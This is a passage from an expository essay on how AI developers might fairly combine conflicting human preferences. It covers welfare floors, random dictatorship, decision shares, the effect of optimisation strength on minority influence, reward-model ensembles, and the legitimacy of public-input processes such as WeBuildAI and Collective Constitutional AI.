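| −0.1 | 60% | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 1.5, A and B tie, so the raised weights alone don't determine the lottery. The developer has to find the impact that meets the floors and then work back to a model that produces it.

A floor of zero is always possible, because a model that tosses a coin on every question meets it. Higher floors may be impossible when people want opposite things. The developer could also set each person's floor as a fraction of the most that person could get, or set the same floor for everyone, as high as any policy can meet.

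Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a weaker protection in which people accept losses that do enough good for others. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 represents their public spirit, and a policy is acceptable to someone if (1 − γ) times her loss is no more than γ times the average gain. In the example, moving from a coin toss to always giving A lowers the welfare of each of the 40 by 0.5 and raises the average by 0.1. They would have to accept this if γ were above about 0.83. The developer would need good evidence before assuming that much public spirit.

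### How the floors performed

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, Moral Machine dilemmas and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers reduced the responses to 15 features and estimated separate weights for each annotator.

Without floors, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both when the researchers maximised total welfare and when they simulated pooled feedback training. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the floors rose. The researchers graph this decline but don't state its size. Most of it came from a small number of people whose floors were binding, and removing any of them would have made everyone else better off.

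These guarantees apply to estimated preferences, and the quality of the estimates varied a lot. The linear model correctly predicted 88% of held-out choices about kidneys, 75% in the chatbot data and only 60% in a sample of 200 Moral Machine participants. In that last sample, its average log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. A floor based on such estimates offers an individual very little protection.

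It is also hard to be sure which people make others worse off. The researchers split each chatbot annotator's choices into random halves and estimated everyone's effect on everyone else from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.90 for kidney allocation. A developer should therefore be cautious about blaming particular annotators for making others worse off.

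More flexible utilities made less difference. Adding squared terms for the features clearly improved predictions only in the kidney dataset. If people's true utilities had this form, a developer who assumed linear utilities would lose at most 4% of the achievable welfare in any of the four datasets. The method also assumes that the developer knows which questions users will ask and has included the features they care about. Even if both assumptions hold, each floor applies to a person's average over all questions, so she could do well on hundreds of trivial questions and badly on the one that matters most to her.

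Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a policy with the same average effect as drawing one annotator at random for each question and answering as that person would. For kidneys, it achieved 16% less total welfare than the best policy, and the loss was 26% for chatbot responses, 31% for food and 42% for the Moral Machine. The losses were larger where people were more evenly divided. When the simulated choices were highly consistent, however, this policy spread welfare more evenly than maximising the total or pooled training did.

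## Giving each person an equal say through randomisation

Voting theorists have a simple rule called random dictatorship, which is to draw one person at random and do what that person prefers, so everyone has the same influence before the draw. Of the 100 people who disagree about basic income, 60 like answer A best and 40 like answer B best, so the rule gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It never gives the balanced answer C, because C is nobody's favourite.

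Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. If someone else's name comes up, your report makes no difference. If your name comes up, you get whatever you named, so you do best by naming what you really want. Under the Borda count, by contrast, the 40 could get a better result by pretending to like C best. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only kind of rule that never rewards lying and always picks an option that everyone ranks first. (The rule may give some people a better chance in the draw than others.)

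Gibbard's theorem allows people to have any preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a narrower setting, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and every question has two answers. They show that more rules then give people no reason to lie, including a majority vote on each question. So if A and B are the only answers, a developer who only wants honest reports could hold a majority vote and always give the winner, A. The reason to use a lottery instead is that the 40 should have some influence on the result.

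### Decision shares

Caiata and colleagues measure that influence directly. They study a system that repeatedly picks one option for a whole group and learns how much each person likes it. A person's decision share is the probability that the system picks her favourite option, or one of her favourites if several tie. They call a policy procedurally fair if we can divide its probability among N people so that

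- each person has a share of 1/N,
- each person's share goes only to her favourite options, and
- the shares that go to an option add up to its probability.

In the basic income example, each person has one percentage point of probability to assign, so only the 60/40 lottery qualifies. The definition also protects groups. If a group makes up 40% of the people, the system must pick some member's favourite at least 40% of the time.

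A single objective can produce such a policy. If sᵢ is person i's decision share, the developer maximises

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

which is the Nash product with decision shares in place of utilities. In the example, this product is highest when A has a probability of 60% and B has 40%. Any probability on C would be wasted.

To prove this in general, we add up 1/sᵢ for each option over the people who count it among their favourites. At the maximum, this sum must be the same for every option in use, since otherwise moving a little probability to an option with a larger sum would raise the product. The average of the sums, weighted by the options' probabilities, is N, because each person contributes sᵢ × 1/sᵢ = 1 to it. The sum for every option in use is therefore N. We then credit person i with pₖ/(N × sᵢ) of the probability pₖ of each of her favourite options k. Her credits add up to 1/N, and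 everyone's credits for option k add up to pₖ, as the definition requires.

When people have several favourites, more than one policy can be procedurally fair. Suppose Ann likes only X, and Bob likes X and Y equally. Tossing a coin between X and Y is fair, because Bob can assign his half of the probability to Y. But always choosing X gives both of them a decision share of 1, so that policy maximises the product of their decision shares.

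Ties also bring back a reason to lie. Suppose Ann likes X and Y equally, Bob likes only X, Cat likes Y and Z equally, and Dan likes only Z. If they all tell the truth, the product is highest when X and Z each have a probability of 50%, so Ann gets a favourite half the time. If she claims to like only Y, the probabilities become 25% for X and 37.5% each for Y and Z. She then gets a favourite 62.5% of the time, because Bob's support still gives X a 25% chance. The objective is therefore as safe from lying as random dictatorship only when everyone has a single favourite.

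The developer needs less information for this objective than for the sum, product or minimum of utilities. It uses only people's favourites, so nobody has to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Adding a paraphrase of B doesn't help or hurt A's supporters, since it can only divide the share of the 40 people who favour B between two versions of the same answer. Someone's favourite is harder to identify when an assistant could write almost anything. In practice, the developer would have to choose a short list of answers or predict which one each person would like best.

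Caiata and colleagues also give every policy a fairness score between 0 and 1. It is the largest total share that we can assign to people's favourites without giving anyone more than 1/N or using more of an option than the policy provides. In the basic income example, that is the smaller of 0.6 and A's probability, plus the smaller of 0.4 and B's probability:

| Policy | Fairness score | Each of the 60 expects | Each of the 40 expects |
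|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

### When everyone prefers the compromise

The policy with the lowest fairness score is better for all 100 people than the policy with the highest. Ranking policies by this score therefore violates the Pareto principle for lotteries. This is the kind of case Kaplow and Shavell warned about, in which an objective that gives weight to something besides utility ranks one policy above another that is better for everyone.

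Caiata and colleagues accept this loss of efficiency because, on their view, "any inefficiency arising from preserving representation is not a defect". They treat influence as something people can't trade, like a ballot that counts only towards the voter's first choice. They argue that a good second choice may compensate someone for not getting her favourite, but it doesn't replace having a say.

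This defence is stronger when a compromise suits some people and not others. The child who always rides in the back-right seat may get as much utility as her sibling, but she can reasonably complain that she never sits in front. But when all 100 people would choose C over the lottery, it is hard to see who could complain about C. A share of the decision also seems worth less if the person who holds it is not allowed to use it to get something she prefers.

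One of the proofs by Caiata and colleagues shows how much utility can be lost when people get an equal say. Ann values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, and Bob values X at 0 and Y at 1. Maximising the product of their utilities always selects Y, which leaves Ann with no decision share. Giving them equal shares means tossing a coin between X and Y, which raises Ann's expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995 and lowers Bob's from 1 to 0.5.

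Chang's idea of a right that people lose only if everyone prefers something else could soften this. The 100 people would be entitled to the 60/40 lottery, but the system would give them C if C were worth 0.7. If C were worth 0.55, the 60 would be worse off with C, so everyone would keep the lottery. However, unanimous consent is difficult to get from millions of users, and the system would need to know people's utilities as well as their favourites, which gives them new ways to misreport.

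### How much does equal say cost?

Caiata and colleagues prove that no policy can always combine equal decision shares with either the highest total utility or the most equal utilities. Their proof uses examples like this one. One person gets a utility of 0.5 from option X and nothing from option Y, and two others get 1 from Y and nothing from X. Equal say requires a 1/3 chance of X. The highest total requires always choosing Y, and equal expected utilities require a 2/3 chance of X, which gives everyone 1/3.

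Such examples don't show how large or common the conflict is, so the researchers also ran simulations. They generated 7,776 cases with two to ten people and two to ten options, drew each person's utilities at random, and found the best policy for each of several objectives. The equality score below is 1 when utilities are as equal as possible, and the last column is the share of the highest possible total utility:

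| What the policy maximises | Fairness score | Equality score | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sum of utilities | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Product of utilities | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Minimum utility | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Equality of utilities | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Averaged over random utilities, equal say reduced total utility by only 3%, but few random cases contain an option that is everyone's close second choice. In the basic income example, the 60/40 lottery has a total utility of 52, only 74% of C's 70.

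In a further test with real rankings of four options by 50 people, giving each person an equal say reduced total utility by 10%. The policy with the highest total utility had a fairness score of 0.38, which corresponds to 19 of the 50 people getting their favourite. The rankings came from a task in which online workers sorted pictures by the number of dots in them. That task has a correct answer, so the disagreements were mistakes, and it isn't clear why anyone would want a system to represent them proportionately. The researchers assigned the utilities themselves, from 0.9 for a first choice down to 0.1 for a last. The two tests provide little evidence of how much utility would be lost if an AI assistant gave each person an equal say.

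### How optimisation removes a minority's share

Developers who use pooled feedback training may already have something close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this training produces a model with the same average effect as picking a random labeller for each question and copying her choice. Their result differs from the finding that pooled training selects the answer with the highest Borda score because the two apply to different strengths of policy optimisation after the developer fits the reward model.

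Take the version of the example with only A and B. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the original model gives both answers equally often and the strength of optimisation is 1/β, where β is the penalty for drifting from the original model, A's share after training is

1.5^strength / (1 + 1.5^strength).

| Strength | A | B | Fairness score |
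|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.60 |

At a strength of 1, the policy reproduces the labellers' split. At 20, the 40 have almost no influence, although the same reward model predicts their choices just as well. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability. The random-labeller result assumes that the model picks between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores predict, which corresponds to a strength of 1 and a neutral starting point. If the original model gave A 80% of the time, a strength of 1 would give A 86% of the time.

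Setting the strength to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the same setting applies to every question. If 90% of labellers prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, a strength of 1 gives the incorrect answer 10% of the time. A strength of 5 reduces that to about once in 59,000 answers, but it also cuts B's share of the basic income answers from 40% to 12%. A developer who wants proportionate answers to questions of taste and correct answers to questions of fact would have to treat the two kinds of question differently.

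The match with a random labeller also depends on there being only two answers. When C is available too, a strength of 1 gives A about 43% of the time, C 33% and B 25%, even though a random dictatorship would never choose C. A labeller who has to choose between C and her least favourite answer will pick C, and that choice raises C's score in the reward model.

The match also doesn't have to hold on every question. In the earlier example of a reward model that used only humour and length, everyone preferred one answer in the third pair, so a random labeller would always pick it. The fitted model picks it only 48% of the time. On the first pair, the model picks the humorous answer 75% of the time instead of 80%. The answers in that pair differ ten times as much in humour as those in the third, so the small error there cancels the large one.

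Labellers can also exaggerate. Suppose someone mildly prefers A and, if she labelled honestly, would choose it in 73% of comparisons. By choosing A every time, she makes the model give A more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always benefits the labeller when labels reflect how strongly people feel. If labellers already choose their preferred answer every time, they cannot exaggerate, and in this two-answer setting they gain nothing by lying. If each labeller also provides the same share of the labels on every question, the method works like a random dictatorship in which her chance of being drawn equals her share of the labels.

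### Can one model stand in for the draw?

A random dictatorship would need a separate model for each person and would pick one at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask when one model with fixed parameters can give everyone the same average welfare as this random draw. They use the impact vector, a short list of numbers that summarises how a model's choices affect people. The random draw's impact vector is the average of everyone's favourite impact vectors. One model can match it exactly if this average lies inside the range of possible impact vectors rather than on the edge.

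Suppose half of all questions offer a humorous or a serious answer, and the other half a detailed or a brief one. Of 100 people, 60 want humour, 40 want seriousness, and all want detail. The draw selects the humorous answer 60% of the time when it is offered, and the detailed answer every time. A model can match the first result with a weight of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 on humour. It can only approximate the second, because no finite weight on detail raises the probability of choosing it to 100%. This gap arises because the preference for detail is unanimous. If one person wanted brief answers instead, the target would be 99%, and a weight of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 on detail would meet it exactly.

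So a model that answers at random can give people the same average results as a draw among them, without the system picking a person. But the guarantee covers only averages. Drawing one person to decide every question has the same average effect as a new draw for each question, yet either the 60 or the 40 would never get the kind of answer they want, whether humorous or serious.

Equal say can also be very costly when a few people care much more than everyone else. Suppose 99 people value X at 0.001 and Y at 0, and one person values X at 0 and Y at 1. Always choosing Y has a total utility of 1. A random dictatorship chooses X 99% of the time, and its expected total is

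0.99 × 0.099 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, once there are at least two features to disagree about, the loss has no upper limit. Whatever chances the developer assigns to people in advance, some set of preferences reduces the benefit to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This is compatible with a guarantee from Caiata and colleagues that each of N people gets at least 1/N of the most utility she could have, and so that the total is at least 1/N of the best possible. The guarantee counts utility from zero, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues count it from what people would get if the model tossed a coin on every question. On that scale, the random dictatorship in this example scores below zero. The guarantee is also weak if N is a million. The losses reported earlier for four real datasets were much smaller than this worst case.

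### Maximal lotteries

Some voting rules use chance for a different reason. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options. If we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, then ask a random person which she prefers, the maximal lottery's option wins at least half the time. Nash learning from human feedback, the alternative to RLHF with the better worst-case guarantee, looks for a policy with the same property among those that a developer allows.

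In the basic income example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery gives A every time. The minority of 40 has no more influence than it would under a majority vote. The maximal lottery randomises only when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, it gives each answer a probability of one third.

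A developer might want this lottery rule for its own sake, since it settles cycles without an arbitrary tie-break and never favours another answer over one that beats every alternative by a majority. But it gives minorities no share of their own, so whether a rule uses a lottery is not a good test of whether it gives people an equal say.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can preserve a minority's share under strong optimisation by training several reward models instead of one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose giving each reward model a weight and training a separate policy on each. They call the ensemble of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

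For basic income, two reward models are enough, one ranking the answers A, C, B with a weight of 60% and the other ranking them B, C, A with a weight of 40%. For each question, the system can draw one of the two policies trained on these models, using the weights as probabilities. The split stays at 60/40 however strongly the developer optimises the policies, because the first converges on A and the second on B. The system could also show both answers or let users choose a policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues recommend random draws mainly for creative work, where variety is useful in itself.

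An attraction of the method is that the developer doesn't need to know who made which comparison. This is also its main weakness as a way of giving people an equal say, because different populations can produce the same pairwise results:

| Ranking | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| A, B, C | – | 40% |
| C, B, A | – | 40% |
| B, C, A | 40% | – |

In both ensembles, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated. But the second never gives answer B, which 40 of the 100 people like best, and gives them C instead. The researchers acknowledge that one can't determine the true mix of preferences from pairwise results, and they aim for any calibrated ensemble. A developer who wants to guarantee decision shares has to record who made each comparison after all.

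Calibrated ensembles can be small. If we pick k annotators at random and use each one's preferences as a reward model, the expected squared error for a pair of answers is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of people who prefer the first answer. This is never more than 1/(4k), so with 25 reward models the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. That is tolerable for a 60/40 split, but 25 random picks have about a 28% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is also computationally hard, even for a single question with known results, so the researchers use an approximate training method.

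They also prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree sharply with the population without losing too much calibration. This could keep out extreme views, but it could also remove a minority simply for being small. Suppose 90% of people share one ranking and 10% hold the exact opposite. The minority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, and the majority's disagrees 10% of the time. If the developer removes every reward model that disagrees more than five times as often as the one that disagrees least, the minority loses its whole share.

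### Taking turns

If a group makes the same kind of decision many times, its members can take turns. If the two children in the car swap the front and back-right seats on every trip, they have equal influence and each averages 0.75, up from the 0.5 that each got in the earlier arrangement.

Taking turns gives each side its share more reliably than random draws do. Suppose someone in the minority asks an assistant ten questions that divide people 60 to 40. If a separate 60/40 draw decides each answer, there is about a 5% chance that her side's answer comes up at most once. A fixed rotation of A, A, B, A, B, where B is her side's answer, gives it to her exactly four times. With the rotation, she also gains nothing by asking again until she sees the answer she wants.

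A system that rotates between people's preferences must keep track of whose turn it is. The turns must also be worth about the same, since a minority that decides only greetings and punctuation has little reason to accept losing on medical advice. And if people can see whose turn is next, they may bring forward or postpone the questions that matter most to them. A random draw prevents this because nobody can predict the result.

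### Unequal claims

People don't always deserve equal influence. One patient may have a stronger claim to a treatment than another, and someone whom an answer would harm may deserve more say than someone merely curious. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies Broome's theory of fairness to AI and concludes that people should be treated in proportion to the strength of their claims, which requires some randomness in the decisions themselves. If two people want one hospital appointment and one claim is three times as strong as the other, their chances would be 75% and 25%, whereas always choosing the stronger claim would ignore the weaker one.

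The abstract adds that this matters more for AI because one system can make very many decisions and many organisations may use the same system or data. Suppose ten employers use the same screening model and all reject an applicant who falls just below its cut-off. If each employer instead gave her an independent 30% chance of an interview, she would have a 97% chance of getting at least one. The draws must be separate, because her chance would still be 30% if the employers shared a single draw.

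A random dictatorship can easily accommodate unequal weights. If each of the 40 people who prefer B had twice the usual weight, A would have a probability of 60/140, or 43%, and B would have 57%. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that people would still have no reason to lie about their preferences, provided the weights don't depend on what they report. That condition is difficult to meet when the evidence for a person's claim comes from that person. Patients who know that being in pain improves their chances have a reason to overstate it, so the developer needs independent evidence, such as a medical assessment.

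### When not to draw lots

A rule that gives every preference its share also gives a share to preferences that nobody should act on. If one person in a thousand wants an assistant to explain how to build a bomb to anyone who asks, a random dictatorship would provide the instructions in response to about 1,000 of every million requests for them. Random dictatorship is also unsuitable for questions of fact. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on how many people believe in it, and giving a patient a fair chance of the right dose doesn't make up for the harm a wrong dose does.

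Some decisions have to be consistent. A society can choose either side of the road for driving, but a self-driving car can't choose a side at random for each trip. A lottery can settle such a question once, and everyone must then follow the result. Consistency matters for a different reason when an official decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit. If two applicants have identical cases and the rules entitle both to the benefit, giving it to only one of them by lottery wrongs the other, because there was enough for both.

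A developer could handle these cases by first removing answers that are dangerous, false or unlawful, then drawing lots among the rest. People would have an equal say only in the draw. If the developer removed answer B as too misleading, the 40 people who prefer it would lose their entire share before the draw.

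## Running the process that sets the objective

Suppose the developer drops answer B from the draw because its staff consider it misleading. The 40 people who prefer B may agree that some answers must be excluded, but they can still ask who judged B, why they rejected it and whether anyone could overturn the decision. Better odds in the draw wouldn't address their complaint, which is about how the developer made the objective.

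### What a score over policies leaves out

Imagine two companies whose assistants have the same policy, so they behave identically. The first company set its assistant's objective through a public assembly, published its reasons and hears appeals. The second stole a copy of the finished model. Any objective that scores outcomes or policies must score both assistants the same, even if only the first company's process was legitimate.

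The developer could try adding the process to the score. Let W(π) be the welfare from a policy π, and let L(h) be the value of the history h that led to the objective. The developer then maximises

W(π) + L(h).

But that history is fixed before training begins, so L(h) is the same for every policy the developer could still choose. The policy with the highest W(π) therefore also has the highest total. An outsider can use the extra term to rank the two companies, but it doesn't affect what either of them trains.

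Legitimacy also depends on what people can do after a decision is made, and a policy can affect that. An assistant might explain to a user how to appeal, or it might talk her out of appealing. A developer can reward the explanation and penalise the discouragement, which seems worth doing. But this only helps if an appeals process exists, and rewarding the assistant can't create one. Someone also has to decide how much weight the new reward term gets relative to the others, and people can contest that decision too.

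### If only results matter

Some people would deny that anything is missing, because they think a good process is simply one that tends to produce good decisions. Voting, for example, can combine scattered knowledge. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Welfarists can add that people often care how a decision is made, as the woman with the traffic ticket did, so their utilities already include whatever the process is worth to them.

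If only results matter, a company that could predict exactly what a public assembly would decide would lose nothing by not holding one, and would save everyone's time. People might resent being bypassed, but the company could avoid that by not telling them. This is hard to accept because it makes secrecy an improvement. Someone who thinks only results matter can reply that no company predicts this well and that secret power invites abuse, so a firm rule of holding real assemblies has better results. In practice that is a good reply, and it leads to much the same advice as the view that fair process matters in itself.

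Gabriel (2020) gives a reason to hold the assembly even if everyone knows what it would decide. A good argument can justify a principle, but a vote also shows that people have actively endorsed it, and he thinks this makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be. He doubts that less powerful AI needs such endorsement, but systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may.

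Experimental evidence suggests that people value being heard even when it changes nothing. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) studied 179 undergraduates who worked on a task towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those with no say did, even though the goal was already fixed when they spoke.

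This supports the welfarist's claim that people have preferences about process. It helps less in deciding whether a process is legitimate, because the experiment measured only how fair the procedure seemed. It also suggests that a company could make its process seem fairer by inviting comments it doesn't intend to use. The students had little at stake, and people who want to change an AI system that affects their work or health may be harder to satisfy.

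### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into an AI would impose one group's values on the rest. He therefore considers three ways to choose principles fairly.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. In the basic income example, both camps might agree that an assistant should present the evidence on disputed policies. The 60 might expect the evidence to support them, while the 40 might worry about losing a vote. That principle would lead to answer C without anyone adding up utilities. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising case of global agreement, but he is cautious about the many published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 documents found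 that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but private companies had written the largest share, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. People who endorse "fairness" may also disagree about whether it covers outcomes as well as processes.

Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and that they might give priority to the worst-off. But Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for maximizing average utility, so the veil alone doesn't determine which principle they would choose.

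The third approach is to combine people's views, either continuously through social choice methods or through discussion and votes on general principles. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to continuous aggregation. Voting on principles could lead to a regress, because people first have to agree on how to vote and who takes part. He takes some comfort from Sen's view that no perfect system exists and that designing a workable one is an art.

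These approaches can be combined. Gabriel says a good process would give nobody an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed principles that cover most cases and last. It would also allow for the possibility that most people are wrong, as they have been about serious injustices in the past. Allowing for this makes it harder for the principles to last, because making them easy to correct also makes them easy to abandon.

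Gabriel still seems to rely on moral theory, because he assumes that people are free and equal, which some people reject. But any way of choosing principles has to assume something about whose agreement matters, and his assumption at least gives each person a reason to expect to be heard.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, use this approach to argue that two common aims for AI, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant for a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave. Helping the landlord may harm the tenant, and the slogan doesn't specify how much pressure is acceptable. They also think both aims have the wrong kind of justification, since neither adequately addresses the need to justify how an AI system operates. They argue that developers should instead align AI with principles produced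 by fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that a society has actively endorsed, and adds that these may vary with the practice and local customs.

A fair process may not be enough. In an essay on justice, Gabriel holds that when AI systems fall under society's norms of justice, they must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. On this view, an assembly could follow every rule and still choose an objective that the developer should reject.

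### Norms that each person can accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate its norms, much as societies have separate rules for driving and medicine. They draw on contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that people could reasonably accept. On their view, developers should justify an AI's objective to everyone it affects, and the objective should be one that nobody could reasonably reject. For example, the owners of copyrighted stories might get a veto over a model that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy it.

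Much of their case is practical. No AI company has an incentive to serve all of humanity impartially, whereas self-interested companies and users can all gain from norms that prevent conflict. A limited set of rules is also easier to learn and debate than everyone's preferences about everything.

One way to apply the idea is to compare the strongest complaint that any individual has against each option. If the assistant always gives A, each of the 40 gets 0.7 less than she would from C. If it always gives C, each of the 60 gets only 0.3 less than she would from A, so C is easier to justify to everyone. Without C, each of the 40 would have as strong a complaint against A as each of the 60 would have against B, and this method would give no answer unless the number of people on each side can break ties.

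An objective could easily minimise the largest complaint, so a single number may capture the result of contractualist reasoning, but it does not capture the justification. The 40 are also owed the reasoning and a chance to dispute it, including the claim that 0.7 to one person means the same as 0.7 to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sceptical of such comparisons, which is a reason to prefer actual negotiation to this calculation.

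Real agreement may be impossible, so they suggest several responses. Each group can run its own system if that system barely affects outsiders. If it does affect them, people can still try to negotiate minimum safety standards. A developer can also use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Gabriel and Franklin's *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* similarly discusses a contractualist approach that identifies principles through impartial deliberation.

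Relying on hypothetical agreement raises the same problem as a company predicting what an assembly would decide instead of holding one. Hypothetical agreement may sensibly fill gaps in a contract that people have already made. It is much weaker as the sole basis for an objective, because nobody has actually consented and the developer usually decides what people would have accepted. Actual bargaining has a different weakness, because a rich company can walk away more easily than its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair agreements need suitable political and economic conditions, and they call for investment in democratic bodies and participatory design.

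They also separate the rule an AI system follows from the standard by which we judge it. A developer may use a weighted sum because it is practical, without believing that the option with the highest sum is always right. The people affected can then authorise a formula for a particular purpose and keep the power to replace it.

### Where the moral choices go

If combining people's views only moves the moral choices, as Baum and Slavkovik argue, one place they go is the choice of rule. Their example is a system that has to censor or publish "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph from the Vietnam War. A simplified version of their analysis lists three considerations:

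| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
| Publish | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable |

If an option needs at least two favourable entries, only publishing is permissible. If one unfavourable entry is enough to rule an option out, neither is permissible, and the system needs some other way to decide. A poll could help the developer fill in the table, but it would not determine which rule to apply. The developer could also poll people about the rule, but someone would have to write that question.

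Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some decisions shouldn't be collective. A person who thinks nudity is wrong might want her own phone to block nude images, and deciding this by a vote among all users would violate her autonomy. In a hospital, a doctor's role might justify letting the doctor overrule the system. Without rejecting collective input, Baum and Slavkovik ask designers to make their assumptions explicit, let people challenge them, and be ready to change them.

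In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe the many choices a developer makes, including whether to build a system at all, what data to collect, how to label it, which architecture and training objective to use, how to fine-tune the model and when it is ready for release. They think the people affected have a legitimate interest in every stage. They warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion on the more specialised choices, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group gets.

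Some proposals for running this process use existing voting methods. Suppose five groups propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40% as the maximum error rate at which a system can be released. The average is 10.2%, and the last group could raise it further by proposing a higher rate. The median is 3%, and it would stay at 3% however high a rate the last group proposed.

They also model the finished system as a function

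f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the answer. The developer isn't one of the stakeholders, because it decides what f is. This is a realistic feature of the model. Even a perfectly fair f leaves the developer with the power to replace it.

Bachmann and colleagues adapt conditions from voting theory. They point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring all its stakeholders equally. Their participation condition requires that nobody gets a worse answer by stating her preferences than by staying silent. A developer could measure how often this holds. If ten stakeholders each compare 100 pairs of answers, and stating preferences leads to a worse answer in 30 of the 1,000 comparisons, the system meets the condition 97% of the time. But a system that ignores everyone would score 100% on this test, since stating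 preferences never changes its answers. A useful audit therefore also has to measure how much the answers change when stakeholders state different preferences.

Their model is conceptual, and they report no experiments. It is better suited to testing influence than legitimacy, because f doesn't record what reasons people received or whether they had a chance to revise the rule.

### Three attempts at public input

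Several projects have tried to give people a say in an AI system's objective. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to local organisations. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. OpenAI's collective alignment project published the results of a survey on its Model Spec in 2025. The projects gave people different kinds of power:

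| | WeBuildAI | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients | About 1,000 American adults | More than 1,000 people from several countries |
| Task | Build a model of one's own priorities | Propose and vote on principles | Rank sample answers |
| Method of combining views | Weighted Borda count | Agreement across opinion groups | Comparison with the company's existing rules |
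| Final decision | The charity's dispatcher | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The participants in WeBuildAI had the most direct influence. Each compared possible recipients or wrote explicit rules until they had a model they felt represented their views. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight. When the researchers applied the resulting algorithm to past donations, it assigned more food to needier areas than the staff had, without making trips much longer.

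Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, credits this approach with involving stakeholders and winning their support. The approach suits a charity whose stakeholders are easy to identify and whose choices are similar from day to day, but few people could build a model of their views on everything a chatbot might say. The participants were also a small group, so we can infer little from their satisfaction about the many people who depend on the food and did not take part.

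Collective Constitutional AI instead asked about general principles, using a sample that broadly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers favoured statements with support in every group by scoring each statement roughly as the product of the groups' approval rates.

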